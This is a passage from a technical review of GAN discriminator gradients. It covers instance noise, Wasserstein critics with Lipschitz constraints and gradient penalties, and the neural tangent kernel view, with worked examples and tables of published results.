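where $F$ is a constant, the value of the distance being measured. The formula again uses only the densities at $x$. If $\mu$ is an even mixture of the real and generated distributions and the two do not overlap, the score works out as $+1$ on real data and $-1$ on generated data. The restriction limits how large the scores are, but not how steeply they change between one point and another.

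| GAN | Optimal score at $x$ | Value at a generated sample with no real data nearby | Vanishing gradient | Uninformative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $\log\frac{p}{q}$ | $-\infty$ | Yes | Yes |
| Least-squares | $\frac{p}{p+q}$ | 0 | No | Yes |
| Fisher, $\mu=\frac{p+q}{2}$ | $\frac{1}{F}\frac{p-q}{\mu}$ | $-1$ | No | Yes |

The last two columns follow Zhou and colleagues' classification. Their "no" for vanishing applies mainly to the weight that multiplies $\nabla f$, so a least-squares discriminator that is flat around the generated samples would still give a zero gradient.

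To separate the two defects completely, Zhou and colleagues consider real and generated distributions on the same set of isolated points, with different probabilities. Suppose the points are 0 and 10, the real data have 90% of their probability at 0 and 10% at 10, and the generator puts half at each. The optimal scores are $\log 1.8 \approx 0.59$ at 0 and $\log 0.2 \approx -1.61$ at 10. These correspond to probabilities of 0.64 and 0.17, so the discriminator is not overconfident and neither standard loss saturates. But the objective fixes only these two scores, and a function can pass through both with any slope at either point. If the discriminator is a straight line through them, its slope is $-0.22$ everywhere. Samples at 10 then move toward 0, as they should, but samples at 0 also move left, where there is no data.

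Zhou and colleagues then trained least-squares discriminators on two-dimensional data to see how networks behave where the theory does not determine the gradient. The gradients at generated samples looked close to random. In one test, the real and generated samples covered the same two regions evenly but in different proportions. The optimal score is constant inside each region, so its gradient there should be zero, and at the boundary the gradient is undefined. The trained network gave noisy gradients instead. When the distributions were overlapping Gaussians, the gradient was well defined but led samples greedily to nearby real data, which Zhou and colleagues connect with mode collapse.

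Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiments with several optimizers, learning rates from 0.01 to 0.00001, and networks ranging from a single hidden layer of 1,024 units to 64 layers of 128 units. The learned score surface changed markedly with these settings. This evidence is visual and comes from small synthetic problems. It shows that the gradient's direction can depend on choices unrelated to the data, but not how often this happens with images. Sinn and Rawat point out that limited network capacity and incomplete training may reduce the problem, since a network cannot represent every function. To address the problem, Zhou and colleagues propose limiting how steeply the discriminator's score can change.

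### Blurring both distributions

An older remedy leaves the discriminator unrestricted and instead adds random Gaussian noise to every real and generated image before it reaches the discriminator. *Amortised MAP Inference for Image Super-resolution* proposed this in 2016 under the name instance noise. *DiffRatio* uses the same noise so that the density ratio exists again.

Arjovsky and Bottou derived the gradient that results. Write $\varphi_\sigma$ for the density of noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p_\sigma$ and $q_\sigma$ for the blurred densities. For a generated sample $x = G_\theta(z)$, the gradient of the saturating loss is the average over $z$ of

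$$a(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\varphi_\sigma(x-y)\,\nabla_\theta\|x-y\|^2\big] \;-\; b(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\varphi_\sigma(x-y)\,\nabla_\theta\|x-y\|^2\big]$$

with

$$a = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2\,(p_\sigma(x)+q_\sigma(x))}, \qquad b = a\,\frac{p_\sigma(x)}{q_\sigma(x)}$$

The generator descends this gradient, so the first term moves the sample toward real points and the second moves it away from other generated points. Nearby points have much more weight than distant ones because $\varphi_\sigma$ falls off quickly. The coefficient $b$ is larger than $a$ where real data are denser than generated data, although the paper's commentary on the theorem states the reverse.

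The formula becomes simpler if $m_p(x)$ denotes the average of the real points, weighted by $\varphi_\sigma(x-y)$, and $m_q(x)$ the same average over generated points. The input gradient is then

$$\nabla_x f^*(x) = \frac{m_p(x)-m_q(x)}{\sigma^2}$$

and the saturating loss multiplies it by $D^*(x)$ as usual. If all generated samples sit at 0 and the only real point is at 3, the gradient is $3/\sigma^2$, which points at the real data for any noise level.

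With more than one real point, the noise level affects the direction of the gradient. Suppose the real points are at 3 and $-4$, with equal probability, and the generated samples are still at 0. With $\sigma=1$, the weighted average of the real points is 2.8, so the samples move toward the nearer point. With $\sigma=10$, the average is $-0.44$, close to the midpoint, where there are no real data. Very strong noise reduces the gradient to the difference between the overall averages of the real and generated data.

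### What the blur costs

The generator's update must also use noisy samples. When the discriminator is trained on noisy samples, its loss does not penalize errors on the thin set containing the generator's clean outputs, because a noisy sample lands exactly on that set with probability zero. So a generator trained on its clean outputs can find adversarial examples, inputs that raise the discriminator's score without looking any more real. Arjovsky and Bottou therefore add noise to the generated samples when updating the generator as well, and show that the gradient then equals that of $2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_\sigma, q_\sigma)$.

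The noise also needs to be redrawn during training. Sinn and Rawat show that adding noise to the examples once, before training, only produces another finite list that a discriminator can separate perfectly. Averaging over the noise turns the optimal discriminator into a ratio of kernel density estimates, in which each example contributes a small smooth bump. The best generator for that discriminator still reproduces the training examples for the noise inputs used in training, so averaging gives the generator a direction to move in but does not ensure that it produces anything new.

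In theory, adding Gaussian noise to both distributions does not change the generator's target, because the noisy distributions match only if the clean ones do. *On Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Training with Noise* (2019) extends this to more general noise and trains the discriminator on both clean and noisy samples. However, noise makes small differences harder to detect. Suppose that the real data are at $-0.05$ and $0.05$, and the generator puts every sample at 0. Without noise, the Jensen–Shannon divergence has its maximum value of 0.69. With $\sigma=1$, it is about 0.0000004, so the mistake would be hard to detect from a finite batch.

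Too little noise brings back the original problem. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain that even tiny noise makes the supports overlap in principle, but the space between them holds so little probability that a trained discriminator can still separate them sharply. In the example with points at 0 and 3, noise of $\sigma=0.1$ puts the midpoint 15 standard deviations from either point. The exact gradient there points the right way, but no batch would contain the samples needed to learn it. Lin and colleagues conclude that the best noise level depends on the distance between the two sets and on the discriminator's capacity. They also report that adversarial flow models, a recent class of generators trained with a discriminator, still need gradient penalties, data augmentation and discriminator resets to control vanishing gradients.

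The usual compromise is to start with strong noise and reduce it during training, as the 2016 paper suggested. Sinn and Rawat tried this without a discriminator network, using the density estimates directly. On a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, they lowered the bandwidth, which plays the role of $\sigma$, from 0.8 to 0.025 in six stages of 10,000 iterations. The samples began scattered and gradually gathered around the modes. On handwritten digits, very small bandwidths made training numerically unstable. Very large ones occasionally made the generator collapse to roughly an average image, as expected when the gradient compares little more than averages. Changing the bandwidth in the right direction let the generator recover.

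Gaussian noise may also be a poor way to make real and generated images overlap. *Image Augmentations for GAN Training* (2020) argues that transformations that preserve an image's content also increase the overlap and are much more effective than noise for image generation. Its experiments found lower FID between augmented real and augmented generated images, which suggests more overlap, but some augmentations did not improve the generator's final images. More overlap is not enough if the transformation hides differences that the generator still needs to learn.

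Arjovsky and Bottou had a further reservation: the divergence between blurred distributions depends on the amount of noise, so it is not a property of the two original distributions. They related it to one that is, the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. If $V$ is the total variance of the noise over all pixels, and the blurred samples fit in a ball of diameter $C$, then

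$$W_1(p,q) \le 2\sqrt{V} + 2C\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}(p_\sigma,q_\sigma)}$$

Training can reduce the second term, and lowering the noise reduces the first. For a 32-by-32 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of $\sigma=0.1$ makes the first term about 11, a fifth of the largest possible distance between two such images. The bound is therefore loose at noise levels that visibly blur an image. But its left-hand side falls smoothly to zero as two thin sets approach each other, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them stays at $\log 2$ until they meet.

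## Does a Lipschitz constraint make each gradient point at a real sample?

To reduce the Wasserstein-1 distance, a generator needs a discriminator whose gradient gives each sample the right direction to move. In theory such a discriminator exists, and its gradient at each generated sample points straight at a real one. Trained discriminators vary widely in how accurately they reproduce this direction, and a generator trained with one that tracked the distance closely produced blurry faces.

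### The distance and its dual

A transport plan $\pi$ pairs generated samples $x$ with real samples $y$ so that all the generated probability goes somewhere and every part of the real distribution receives its share. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average length of the journey under the best plan:

$$W_1(p,q) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\,\|y-x\|$$

Searching over plans is feasible for two lists of images and hopeless for everything a generator could produce. Wasserstein GANs therefore use a second formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual:

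$$W_1(p,q) = \max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[f(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)]$$

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them, so its slope never exceeds 1. Half of the claim takes one line. For any plan and any 1-Lipschitz $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] - \mathbb{E}_q[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(y)-f(x)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\|y-x\|$$

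so the gap between the average scores never exceeds the cost of any plan. The harder half is that some function makes the two sides equal.

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou built the Wasserstein GAN on this dual in 2017. They trained a network to act as $f$ and maximize the gap, and called it the critic because it does not classify anything. The generator minimizes $-f$, so the weight on the input gradient is 1 for every sample and there is no sigmoid to saturate.

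### Why the optimal critic points at a real sample

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) derives the gradient of the optimal critic $f^*$. The average rise $f^*(y)-f^*(x)$ over the optimal transport plan equals the average distance $\|y-x\|$, and the rise cannot exceed the distance for any pair. So the rise must equal the distance for almost every pair.

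Now walk in a straight line from a generated sample $x$ to its partner $y$. The score climbs by exactly the length of the walk, and its slope is never above 1. If the score fell behind anywhere, it would have to climb faster than the limit later on. It must therefore climb at rate 1 the whole way. The gradient's component along the line is then 1, its total length is at most 1, and by Pythagoras nothing remains for any other direction. At every point of the segment, including $x$ itself,

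$$\nabla f^*= \frac{y-x}{\|y-x\|}$$

The proposition assumes that $x$ and $y$ differ and that $f^*$ is differentiable on the segment. Differentiability can fail even in the simplest case, where every generated sample is at 0 and all the real data are at 1. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) point out in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* that $\max(x,0)$ is then an optimal critic, and it has a kink at 0, where the generated samples are. They prove that the gradient exists and is the same for every optimal critic if the generated distribution has a density and the plan moves all of its mass. Even at a kink, a small step toward the partner raises the score at rate 1.

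The constraint makes a large difference in the earlier example, where the generator produces only the cluster at 4 and misses the one at $-4$. The density-ratio gradient was negligible, but the optimal Wasserstein critic has slope $-1$ everywhere, because every point on the line has more real probability than generated probability to its left. All the samples therefore move left at full strength, and the Wasserstein distance, which starts at 4, falls as fast as possible. If the whole cluster steps 0.5 to the left and the critic then re-optimizes, the slope becomes $+1$ beyond about 4.6, and the rightmost 14% of samples move back to the right.

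The same example shows that a generated sample's partner need not be the nearest real sample. One optimal plan matches generated and real samples in order, so a sample at 3.33 goes to $-4$, although real data surround it, and a sample at 4.67 goes to 4. The optimal critic gives both samples a gradient of length 1, so the gradient shows the direction to move but not the distance, which is 7.33 units for the first sample and 0.67 for the second.

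### Other losses with a slope limit

Zhou and colleagues asked whether the pointing property belongs to the Wasserstein distance or to the Lipschitz constraint. They gave the discriminator a general loss and a penalty on its Lipschitz constant $k(f)$, the steepest slope it has between any two points:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\phi(f(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\phi(-f(y))] + \lambda\,k(f)^2$$

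The function $\phi$ is increasing and convex. Setting $\phi(t)=t$ gives a Wasserstein critic with adjustable steepness, and setting $\phi(t)=\log(1+e^t)$ gives the original GAN plus a penalty.

Suppose that changing the score at a point $x$, with all other scores fixed, would lower the first two terms. Theorem 2 proves that some other point $y$, real or generated, must then satisfy $|f^*(y)-f^*(x)| = k\|y-x\|$. Otherwise, a small cone-shaped change to the score around $x$ could lower the loss without making the steepest slope any steeper. If a lower score at a generated sample $x$ would reduce the loss, Theorem 3 shows that some real sample $y$ with a higher score satisfies this equality. Two generated samples cannot constrain only each other, because lowering both scores would reduce the loss. Theorem 4 repeats the straight-line argument, so the gradient at $x$ is $k(y-x)/\|y-x\|$.

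When the real and generated data do not overlap, these theorems apply to every generated sample, so each gradient points at some real sample. When they share the same support, Theorem 2 guarantees only that at least one generated sample has a gradient pointing at a real one, as long as the distributions differ. Where the slope is below $k$, the constraint is inactive, so a discriminator with the logistic loss still outputs $\log(p/q)$, and its gradient is again the score difference.

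Penalizing $k$ also fixes a problem with the plain Wasserstein critic. When $q=p$, every 1-Lipschitz function is optimal, including one with slope 1 at every sample. With one real point at 0, one generated sample at 0.05 and a step of 0.1, the sample oscillates between $0.05$ and $-0.05$. With the penalty and $\phi(t)=t$, the discriminator maximizes $kW_1-\lambda k^2$, so $k = W_1/(2\lambda)$ and the step shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. Zhou and colleagues prove that the game has a single equilibrium, where $q=p$ and $k=0$, though this does not show that gradient steps will reach it.

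### The space between the two sets

The constraint must also hold where there are no data. Zhou and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein-1 distance is also the maximum under a weaker condition, which requires $f(y)-f(x)$ to be at most $\|y-x\|$ only when $y$ is real and $x$ is generated. In their example, generated samples are spread along a vertical segment of height 1 at horizontal position 0 in the plane, and real data along a matching segment at position 1, so the distance between the distributions is 1.

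A function that equals 0 on the generated segment and 1 on the real one satisfies the weaker condition and attains that distance. But the condition fixes nothing between the segments, so the score might fall, rise or jump as a sample steps to the right. If the constraint covers all pairs of points, the score must climb evenly from 0 to 1 along every horizontal line, and the push to the right has strength 1. Both versions measure the distance correctly, and only the full constraint yields a direction. (A neural network fills the gap in its own way, and some researchers argue that it needs no explicit constraint.)

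### Enforcing the limit in a network

Nobody can optimize over all 1-Lipschitz functions, so practitioners restrict or penalize a network instead. The first Wasserstein GAN clipped every weight to a range $[-c,c]$, which keeps the critic's slope below some unknown constant $K$. If the critic could represent every $K$-Lipschitz function, clipping would only rescale the result, because the best $K$-Lipschitz function is $K$ times the best 1-Lipschitz one. But Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipped critics learned very simple functions and ignored the finer structure of toy datasets. In a 12-layer critic with clipping thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, they found that the gradient either grew or decayed exponentially from layer to layer.

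They proposed a gradient penalty, and the resulting method goes by the name WGAN-GP. Its critic maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\mathbb{E}_q[f] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big]$$

where $\hat x$ is a random point on the straight line between a random real sample and a random generated one. The choice of lines follows from the proposition, since the optimal critic has slope 1 between true partners. The true partners are unknown, so random pairs stand in for them. The penalty is 1-centred, meaning that it punishes slopes below 1 as well as above. Gulrajani and colleagues used $\lambda=10$ and five critic steps per generator step.

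They then drew 200 network designs at random and trained each on 32-by-32 ImageNet photographs, once with the original GAN loss and once with WGAN-GP. With the threshold for success set at an Inception score of 5 (a measure of image quality; higher is better), 147 designs succeeded only with WGAN-GP, 42 with both, none only with the original loss, and 11 with neither. They did not claim the designs were representative. On a standard design for CIFAR-10, WGAN-GP reached a final score similar to the DCGAN's but took longer.

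Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds the Lipschitz limit into the layers. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input, which it estimates by repeated multiplication. If no layer stretches anything, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, whereas a gradient penalty acts only at the sampled points. This makes the network less flexible, because each layer attains its full stretch only in certain directions, and the network reaches slope 1 only where those directions line up from layer to layer.

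### Measured against the true direction

Zhou and colleagues checked by eye whether the gradients point at real samples. In a two-dimensional test, the real data formed two Gaussian clusters, and the generated data, which were held fixed, formed a third near one of them. With each of four losses, the gradients at the generated samples pointed at real samples. They then used ten CIFAR-10 photographs as the real data and ten noise images as the generated data. Adding larger and larger multiples of the gradient to a noise image visibly produced one of the photographs.

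Ten images are few enough for a network to reach the optimal discriminator, but the standard penalties failed to find it even then. Only MaxGP, which penalizes the largest sampled gradient, succeeded. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) also report in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* that standard methods do not enforce the Lipschitz constraint.

Korotin and colleagues measured the error on larger problems, where the true direction is normally unknown, by working backwards from the answer. They chose a function with slope 1 almost everywhere, the lowest of several cones:

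$$u(x)=\min_n\big(\|x-a_n\|+b_n\big)$$

They took images from a pretrained generator to serve as real data and slid each one down the slope of $u$ along a straight ray. The displaced images served as generated data. By construction $u$ is the optimal critic for this pair, so its gradient is the true direction. (They score generated samples high in part of their paper, and the signs here follow the opposite convention.)

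They trained critics on these fixed pairs and computed the cosine between the learned and true gradient fields, which is 1 when the fields agree perfectly and 0 when they are perpendicular. If samples move with velocity $v$, the Wasserstein-1 distance falls at the rate $\mathbb{E}_q[v\cdot\nabla f^*]$. So for a given root-mean-square speed, samples that follow the gradient of a critic with cosine 0.36 reduce the distance at 36% of the best possible rate.

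| Data | Cones in $u$ | Weight clipping | Spectral normalization | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images (3,072 dimensions) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 16 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| CelebA faces (12,288 dimensions) | 1 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| CelebA faces | 16 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Synthetic, 128 dimensions | 4 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Synthetic, 128 dimensions | 256 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.56 |

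With a gradient penalty, the discriminator's gradients on images are 16 to 23 degrees off the true direction. With weight clipping or spectral normalization, they are 61 to 76 degrees off, which is still far better than chance in thousands of dimensions. Korotin and colleagues suspect that spectral normalization makes the network too inflexible.

The image results probably overstate the gradient penalty's accuracy. With one cone, every true direction lies on a line through a single point, which is an easy pattern for a network to learn. On the synthetic data, the cosine dropped to 0.56 as the pattern became more intricate. The critics also had 20,000 steps to learn a fixed target, whereas a critic in a real GAN gets about five before the generator changes. Korotin and colleagues did not train generators, so the benchmark does not show how much accuracy a generator needs.

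### A soft penalty makes the slope too steep

The same critics misjudged the distance badly, and a small calculation accounts for most of the gradient penalty's error. Suppose that all generated samples sit at one point and all real data at another, a distance $L$ away. A critic with slope $s$ along the line gains $sL$ and pays $\lambda(s-1)^2$. The best slope is

$$s = 1+\frac{L}{2\lambda}$$

The slope $s$ always exceeds 1 and grows with the distance $L$, so the critic's estimate of that distance, $sL$, is too large by a factor of $s$. With $\lambda=10$, this two-point formula comes within about 15% of what Korotin and colleagues measured on images.

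| Image pair | True $W_1$ | Estimate with gradient penalty | Measured factor | Factor from $1+W_1/20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 cone | 29.66 | 66.25 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 cones | 18.82 | 36.16 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| CelebA, 1 cone | 58.24 | 212.07 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| CelebA, 16 cones | 29.78 | 64.38 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The critic trained with spectral normalization, which is meant to keep it 1-Lipschitz, still overestimated the distance on the two CelebA pairs, at 178.77 and 78.77. No 1-Lipschitz function can exceed the true distance, so the critic's slope was above 1 there too. A likely reason is that the usual method normalizes a convolution's table of weights, which does not exactly limit how much the whole convolution can stretch an image.

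Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, found what the penalized critic computes in general. They studied the one-sided penalty, which punishes only slopes above 1, and proved that the critic's best value is the cost of a different transport problem, one in which traffic slows itself down. Let $i(x)$ be the amount of mass passing through a point and $\sigma(x)$ the density of the points at which training samples the penalty. With the coefficient of the penalty written as $\lambda/2$, the cost at each point is

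$$i(x) + \frac{i(x)^2}{2\lambda\,\sigma(x)}$$

The first term alone would give the Wasserstein-1 distance. The second penalizes crowding, less heavily where $\sigma$ is high. The total is strictly greater than the Wasserstein-1 distance whenever the distributions differ, and the excess shrinks no faster than $1/\lambda$ as $\lambda$ grows.

The theorem also changes what the gradient means. The critic's gradient points along the optimal flow of mass, and its length where mass flows is

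$$\|\nabla f(x)\| = 1+\frac{i(x)}{\lambda\,\sigma(x)}$$

Under congestion, a sample's route can bend around a crowded region instead of running straight to its partner, as it does under the plain Wasserstein-1 distance. The gradient at a generated sample gives the initial direction of its route, so it need not point at any real sample. Milne and Nachman suggest that the gradient's extra length speeds up samples that are far from their targets, and that the penalty for crowding discourages collapse onto one point, but they stress that they have not proved either effect. Their exact formula for the gradient assumes that one distribution has a positive density throughout a bounded region, which is not true of image distributions.

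As the distributions approach each other, the extra length disappears, but the 1-centred penalty still pulls the slope toward 1. This is one reason WGAN-GP can circle the solution without reaching it.

### Accurate distances and blurry faces

The generator uses only the critic's gradient, so an inaccurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance might not matter. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) argues that an accurate estimate would be harmful.

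They first confirmed that WGAN-GP is inaccurate. They trained a critic for 300,000 steps on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, for which a linear program gives the exact distance, 41.21. The critic's estimate was about ten times too small after they divided it by the steepest gradient they had sampled. Korotin and colleagues got estimates that were too large because they did not divide by the slope. The CIFAR-10 test is also hard for a critic because both sets contain photographs from the same collection, so the critic may have to memorize which image belongs to which set. Separating photographs from a generator's output is easier. But in a two-dimensional GAN trained on eight Gaussian clusters, where memorizing is not an issue, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the critic's normalized estimate.

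Next they trained generators on CelebA faces with a more accurate method. It replaces the slope penalty with the c-transform, which computes the scores for one batch from the critic's scores for the other and the distances between their samples. This critic tracked the distance between batches very closely, but its generator produced blurry faces, while WGAN-GP produced realistic faces despite tracking the distance poorly.

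Part of the explanation is that the distance between two batches is a poor estimate of the distance between two distributions. Suppose that the real data follow a standard Gaussian in 20 dimensions and that each batch holds a single sample. A perfect generator's sample is on average about 6.2 units from the real one. A generator that always returns the mean is only about 4.4 units away, so it gets a lower loss. Stanczuk and colleagues show that the same problem occurs with larger batches, where the generator with the lowest loss returns the centres of clusters of images, and an average of many faces is a blurry face. They estimate that in 20 dimensions, reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. They also blame the pixel-by-pixel distance, which is a bad measure of how similar two images look.

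The batch c-transform also does little to control the critic between the real and generated samples whose scores it ties together, as the example of the two segments predicts. Kwon and colleagues refined the method and report that their version enforces the Lipschitz constraint, recovers the optimal discriminator accurately and generates competitive images. When Korotin and colleagues tested this version on their image pairs, its distances were closer to the truth than the gradient penalty's in all four cases, but its gradients were much worse, with cosines of 0.50 and 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 and 0.01 on CelebA.

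The image scores of Zhou and colleagues are not evidence for the Wasserstein distance either. They trained generators with six discriminator losses, each with a MaxGP penalty. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein loss $\phi(t)=t$ had an FID of 18.35, the logistic loss 16.47 and the exponential loss 15.64, the best of the six. These figures date from 2019 and later GANs do far better, but the losses can still be compared with each other. The Wasserstein loss came last although it satisfies the conditions of the pointing theorems, and the least-squares loss, which violates them, came second with 15.90. Zhou and colleagues attribute the Wasserstein loss's weakness to drift in the critic's scores, which can happen because adding a constant to all of them leaves the loss unchanged.

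Stanczuk and colleagues credit the success of WGAN-GP to regularization and good hyperparameters. They cite evidence that limiting the discriminator's slope stabilizes GANs whatever the loss, and a large comparison in which the original GAN matched WGAN-GP once both had good hyperparameters. If they are right, the slope limit helps mainly by keeping the gradient moderate and defined in the empty space between real and generated data, and it matters much less whether the gradient points at the real sample that optimal transport would have chosen.

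## What gradient does a trained neural network give in practice?

The discriminator in a real GAN is a network with a particular architecture, trained for a few gradient steps on a finite set of examples. It is neither the optimal function nor the optimal 1-Lipschitz function, so its gradient at a generated sample depends on the architecture and the length of training as well as on the loss.

### What the loss leaves open

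The loss constrains the discriminator's scores only at the training points. In *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs*, Franceschi and colleagues prove that, as a result, there is either no optimal discriminator or infinitely many. The gradient of an optimal discriminator is therefore not uniquely defined. It can be zero at every generated sample, point away from the data, or not exist.

This also weakens the conclusion that a generator cannot learn when real and generated data do not overlap. Suppose there is one real point at 0 and one generated point at $\theta$, and a least-squares discriminator $f$ learns to output 1 on real data and $-1$ on generated data. The generator is trained to bring its sample's score to 0, so its loss is $f(\theta)^2$. With the best discriminator, this loss equals 1 for every $\theta$ other than 0 and its derivative is zero, so the generator appears unable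 to learn.

The generator's update treats the discriminator as fixed, so it uses the slope of the score at $\theta$, which need not be zero even when the generator's loss is constant. The generator can therefore still learn if the discriminator's score rises toward the data in the space between its training points.

### The neural tangent kernel

A network fills that space through its shared parameters. Suppose that one gradient step raises the score at a training point $y$. The step moves the parameters $\vartheta$ by a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of $\nabla_\vartheta f(y)$. Every other input $x$ goes through the same parameters, so its score changes too, by about $\varepsilon\,k(x,y)$, where

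$$k(x,y) = \nabla_\vartheta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\vartheta f(y)$$

This function is the neural tangent kernel. A large $k(x,y)$ means that training on $y$ also moves the score at $x$.

In an ordinary network the kernel changes as the parameters change. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. The discriminator's score after training for time $t$ is then

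$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i c_i(t)\,k(x,x_i)$$

where $f_0$ is the score before training and the sum runs over the training points. With the logistic loss, the coefficient $c_i$ is positive for real points and negative for generated ones. The loss affects only the coefficients, and the architecture fixes the shape of the kernel.

Franceschi and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution at each training time, over the whole space and not only at the training points. They also prove that the solution has a gradient everywhere if the activation functions are smooth. If they are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the gradient exists almost everywhere, provided that the layers have biases (constants that each layer adds to its output).

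### A linear loss descends the MMD

The simplest case is the linear loss of the Wasserstein GAN, without the Lipschitz constraint. All the coefficients then grow at a constant rate, and

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + t\,w(x), \qquad w(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[k(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}[k(x,x')]$$

Here $p$ and $q$ stand for the finite sets of real and generated training points. Statisticians call $w$ the witness function of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that compares average similarities:

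$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim p}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{x,x'\sim q}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\,x\sim q}[k(x,y)]$$

This equals the average of $w$ over real data minus its average over generated data. For characteristic kernels, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The gradient of $w$, like the score difference, has an attraction and a repulsion. Real points pull a generated sample toward them, and other generated points push it away. Unlike the score difference, the gradient of $w$ averages over points instead of dividing densities, so it exists even when the real and generated points do not overlap. If the discriminator restarts from $f_0=0$ before every generator step, free particles that follow its gradient descend the squared MMD, though not necessarily to zero.

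Real GANs don't restart the discriminator, so its score also reflects earlier generated batches. In the formula, doubling the discriminator's training time $t$ doubles the push on each sample without changing its direction, so the number of discriminator steps acts like a step size.

A network's kernel also has some of the same effect as instance noise. Franceschi and colleagues show that, with a Gaussian kernel, the linear loss gives the same discriminator, up to a constant factor, as training on noisy data with a penalty on large scores.

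### Eight Gaussians

To test the theory, Franceschi and colleagues moved free particles instead of training a generator network. The 500 particles started in the middle of a circle of radius 5, and the target was 500 points drawn from eight Gaussians spaced evenly around it. The discriminators were ReLU networks with three hidden layers. The finite ones had 128 units per layer and took one gradient step between particle moves, while the infinitely wide ones used the kernel formulas. For comparison, they also tried a Gaussian radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2s^2}$.

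With the linear loss, the infinitely wide network with biases moved the particles exactly onto the target. The final Sinkhorn divergence, a distance based on optimal transport, was 0.026 for the RBF kernel and 0.097 for the infinitely wide network without biases (lower is better). With the least-squares loss, it was 0.076 for the infinitely wide network with biases, 0.42 for the RBF kernel and 3.07 for the 128-unit network with biases.

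They repeated the test with a target density taken from a greyscale picture, and with particles that start in the shape of the letter A and must form a B. The Sinkhorn divergences were as follows.

| Discriminator | Picture, linear loss | Picture, least squares | A to B, linear loss | A to B, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF kernel | 0.0024 | 0.0075 | 0.0047 | 0.011 |
| ReLU with biases, infinite width | 0.000000003 | 0.0015 | 0.000000003 | 0.0086 |
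| ReLU with biases, 128 units | 0.0050 | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.13 |
| ReLU without biases, infinite width | 0.073 | 0.28 | 0.0061 | 0.10 |
| ReLU without biases, 128 units | 0.093 | 0.16 | 0.037 | 0.026 |

Franceschi and colleagues conclude that neural kernels beat the RBF kernel. That holds for the infinitely wide network with biases, but the network of ordinary size beat the RBF kernel in only one of these four comparisons. The near-zero entries also mean that the particles landed on the training points, so the experiment shows that the gradient leads to the data but doesn't show that it can generate new samples.

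The RBF kernel does worse partly because it pulls only weakly on distant samples. With the width used in these two-dimensional tests ($s^2=2$), a real point pulls a sample with strength 0.39 at distance 1 and 0.005 at distance 5. The pull of a ReLU network with biases stays strong at a distance and fades more slowly as the sample approaches the real point.

Without biases, the network cannot distinguish some generated distributions from the real one. Its kernel is zero whenever either input is the origin, and halving an input halves the kernel. If the real data are split evenly between 0 and a point $y$, and the generator puts all its samples at $y/2$, the witness function is zero everywhere, so the samples receive no gradient.

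In an image experiment that used the linear loss and the infinite-width formulas, 1,024 particles moved from Gaussian noise toward 1,024 handwritten digits or faces. The network with biases gave sharp digits and high-quality faces, while the RBF kernel gave blurry digits and very noisy faces.

### Is a Lipschitz constraint necessary?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, still makes the usual argument for the Wasserstein GAN, that a 1-Lipschitz critic can give smoother signals as the supports move. Franceschi and colleagues argue that the constraint is unnecessary and that the problem lay in the older analyses, which allowed the discriminator to be any function. The gradient of an unconstrained neural discriminator already descends the MMD, and GANs such as DCGAN trained adequately before the Wasserstein GAN existed.

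Zhou and colleagues, who hold the opposing view, found that the score surface of an unconstrained network depends on its training settings. The kernel account predicts this, since depth changes the kernel, and the optimizer and learning rate change how far training gets. Both sides can therefore accept that the network supplies the gradient, but they disagree about whether that gradient is good enough to rely on.

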